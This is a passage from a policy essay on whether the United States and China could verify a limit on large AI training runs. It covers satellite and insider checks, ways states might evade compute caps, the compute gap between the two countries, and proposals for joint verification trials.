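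Interviews with engineers could help expose violations. A training run with hundreds of thousands of chips involves hundreds of engineers, and any of them might reveal a violation. Interviews exposed lies about the Soviet biological program that satellites had missed, but only after a director defected. Amodei's evaluators would do this more regularly at American companies, but Beijing would have to believe them and would probably want Chinese or neutral evaluators among them. A Chinese engineer who reported a violation to foreigners would take a far greater risk than an American who did the same.

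In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, combined such methods into six layers: security features in the chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device, and three layers that rely on people. A cheater would have to defeat several largely independent checks at once. But the researchers cautioned that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

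### What would get past the checks

The 10^27 run could be split across ten sites, each with 33,000 chips and drawing about 48 megawatts. These would be much harder to pick out by satellite among ordinary data centers. Training across distant sites is less efficient, but companies already do some of it, and newer methods let sites exchange results less often. The total number of chips stays the same, so a chip count could still reveal what satellites missed.

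In reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of training, a model makes huge numbers of attempts at practice problems. Small groups of chips can run these attempts, so a limit on network traffic does little to stop them, and to an outsider the work looks like serving customers.

These later stages of training now matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of ability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares openly available models with the same perplexity and finds that their scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. On that estimate, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure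 that the figure holds for the leading companies' private models, and companies under a cap would put more effort into the later stages.

Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of another, also escapes a compute limit because the compute that went into the original model isn't counted in the copier's total. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The loophole narrows if everyone keeps to the limit, because copiers can then learn only from permitted models, but not if the limit binds only one country.

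Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of language ability about every eight months. At that rate, after two years of research, a developer could match the forbidden run with an eighth of the hardware, or about 41,000 chips and 60 megawatts. A fixed limit would therefore restrict less each year, and the parties would have to keep lowering it. The New START limits never needed this, because a warhead built in 2018 was about as destructive as one built in 2010. Because the compute needed keeps falling, an employee of the evaluation group METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks perplexity would be a much better basis for limits than compute alone, though perhaps not the right one.

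### Who has the computers

In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that about 75 percent of the computing power they could identify was in the United States and about 15 percent was in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's machines and would have missed secret Chinese ones, so the real gap was probably somewhat smaller. It was still large, and American limits on chip exports are meant to keep it that way. Anthropic, which has argued for tighter export controls, describes computing power as the most important ingredient of advanced models. Its head of national security policy, Chhabra (2025), told senators that access to chips and the tools for making them was the most significant factor under American control. Anthropic benefits when its Chinese competitors lack chips, but the importance of chips is widely accepted.

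This gap makes it hard to choose a fair limit. Equal ceilings would first constrain the United States, which would give up an advantage it has spent years protecting. Ceilings in proportion to today's totals would make China's inferiority official. The naval treaty of 1922 did this to Japan by allowing it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. Japan accepted the ratio but came to resent it and left the treaty. China already argues that larger nuclear powers should cut their arsenals before it negotiates, and it would probably argue much the same about computers.

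The gap also affects what each side would want to hide. A country short of chips has more reason to improve its methods, concentrate on later training stages and copy others' models, all of which hardware checks miss. American officials could fairly worry that a compute limit would hold back their own companies more than Chinese ones. Chinese officials could reply that a sudden leap is more likely to come from American data centers. Those sites are also easier to monitor, because American companies publish their building plans and financial reports.

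Waiting periods might be easier to agree on. If companies in both countries waited equally long before using a new model for research, neither country would have to accept a lower limit than the other. But the trailing country would have to accept a delay in catching up, and checking compliance would depend almost wholly on insiders, because an inspector cannot tell from a building's heat which model its researchers are using.

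### Now, later or never?

There is a good case that the two countries could verify a simple limit. A 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative found that states could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, particularly those that concern a few large sites. In 2024, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argued that more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, an inspector in a server hall can count the chips without relying on special hardware built into them. On this view, what is mainly missing is political will. That seems right for a limit on data centers above, say, 100 megawatts, which could earn a 3 on the follow-through scale with inspections and perhaps a 2 with satellites alone. It is less convincing for a limit on what a model can do.

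Baker and colleagues are more cautious because they want the checks to protect secrets as well as catch cheaters, and the devices that could do both need years of development. The employees' letter uses similar reasoning. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that without preparation in advance, governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. But models may improve faster than the devices do, which would force governments to choose between intrusive inspections and no inspections.

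Others think a limit is pointless while one country is ahead. They argue that the leading country would give up its advantage and the other would sign only to catch up. Trump's reluctance to add guardrails reflects the American side of this argument. The argument's strength depends on how much a country gains by being first. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticizes the belief that whichever country first builds something like human-level AI will win outright. If that belief is wrong, a few months' lead matters less, and the leading country gives up less by accepting a limit.

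Amodei thinks it is important that democracies stay ahead, which is partly why he rejects a full pause. But according to Mowshowitz, he answers the objection about China by saying that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. He wants both talks with Beijing and strict export controls. That combination makes sense for Washington, but it offers China little in return for letting inspectors in.

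A few people would accept far more intrusion than any of these groups. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would ban the development of superintelligence on the ground that it would kill everyone. According to its preamble, the treaty's stability depends on verification. Governments that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would have reason to open almost any building to inspectors, but neither Washington nor Beijing has said anything to suggest that it believes this.

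The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, urged the two governments to start discussing the speed of AI development at their September session, without expecting a treaty. The published accounts of that session do not mention limits. The governments could still let researchers prepare, as American and Soviet scientists did with seismometers in 1986. American and Chinese engineers could train an openly available model on a thousand chips in a civilian data center in a third country. Half of them would try to cheat while the rest tried to verify the run with the methods above. Both countries would learn which checks a competent engineer can fool, without revealing much.
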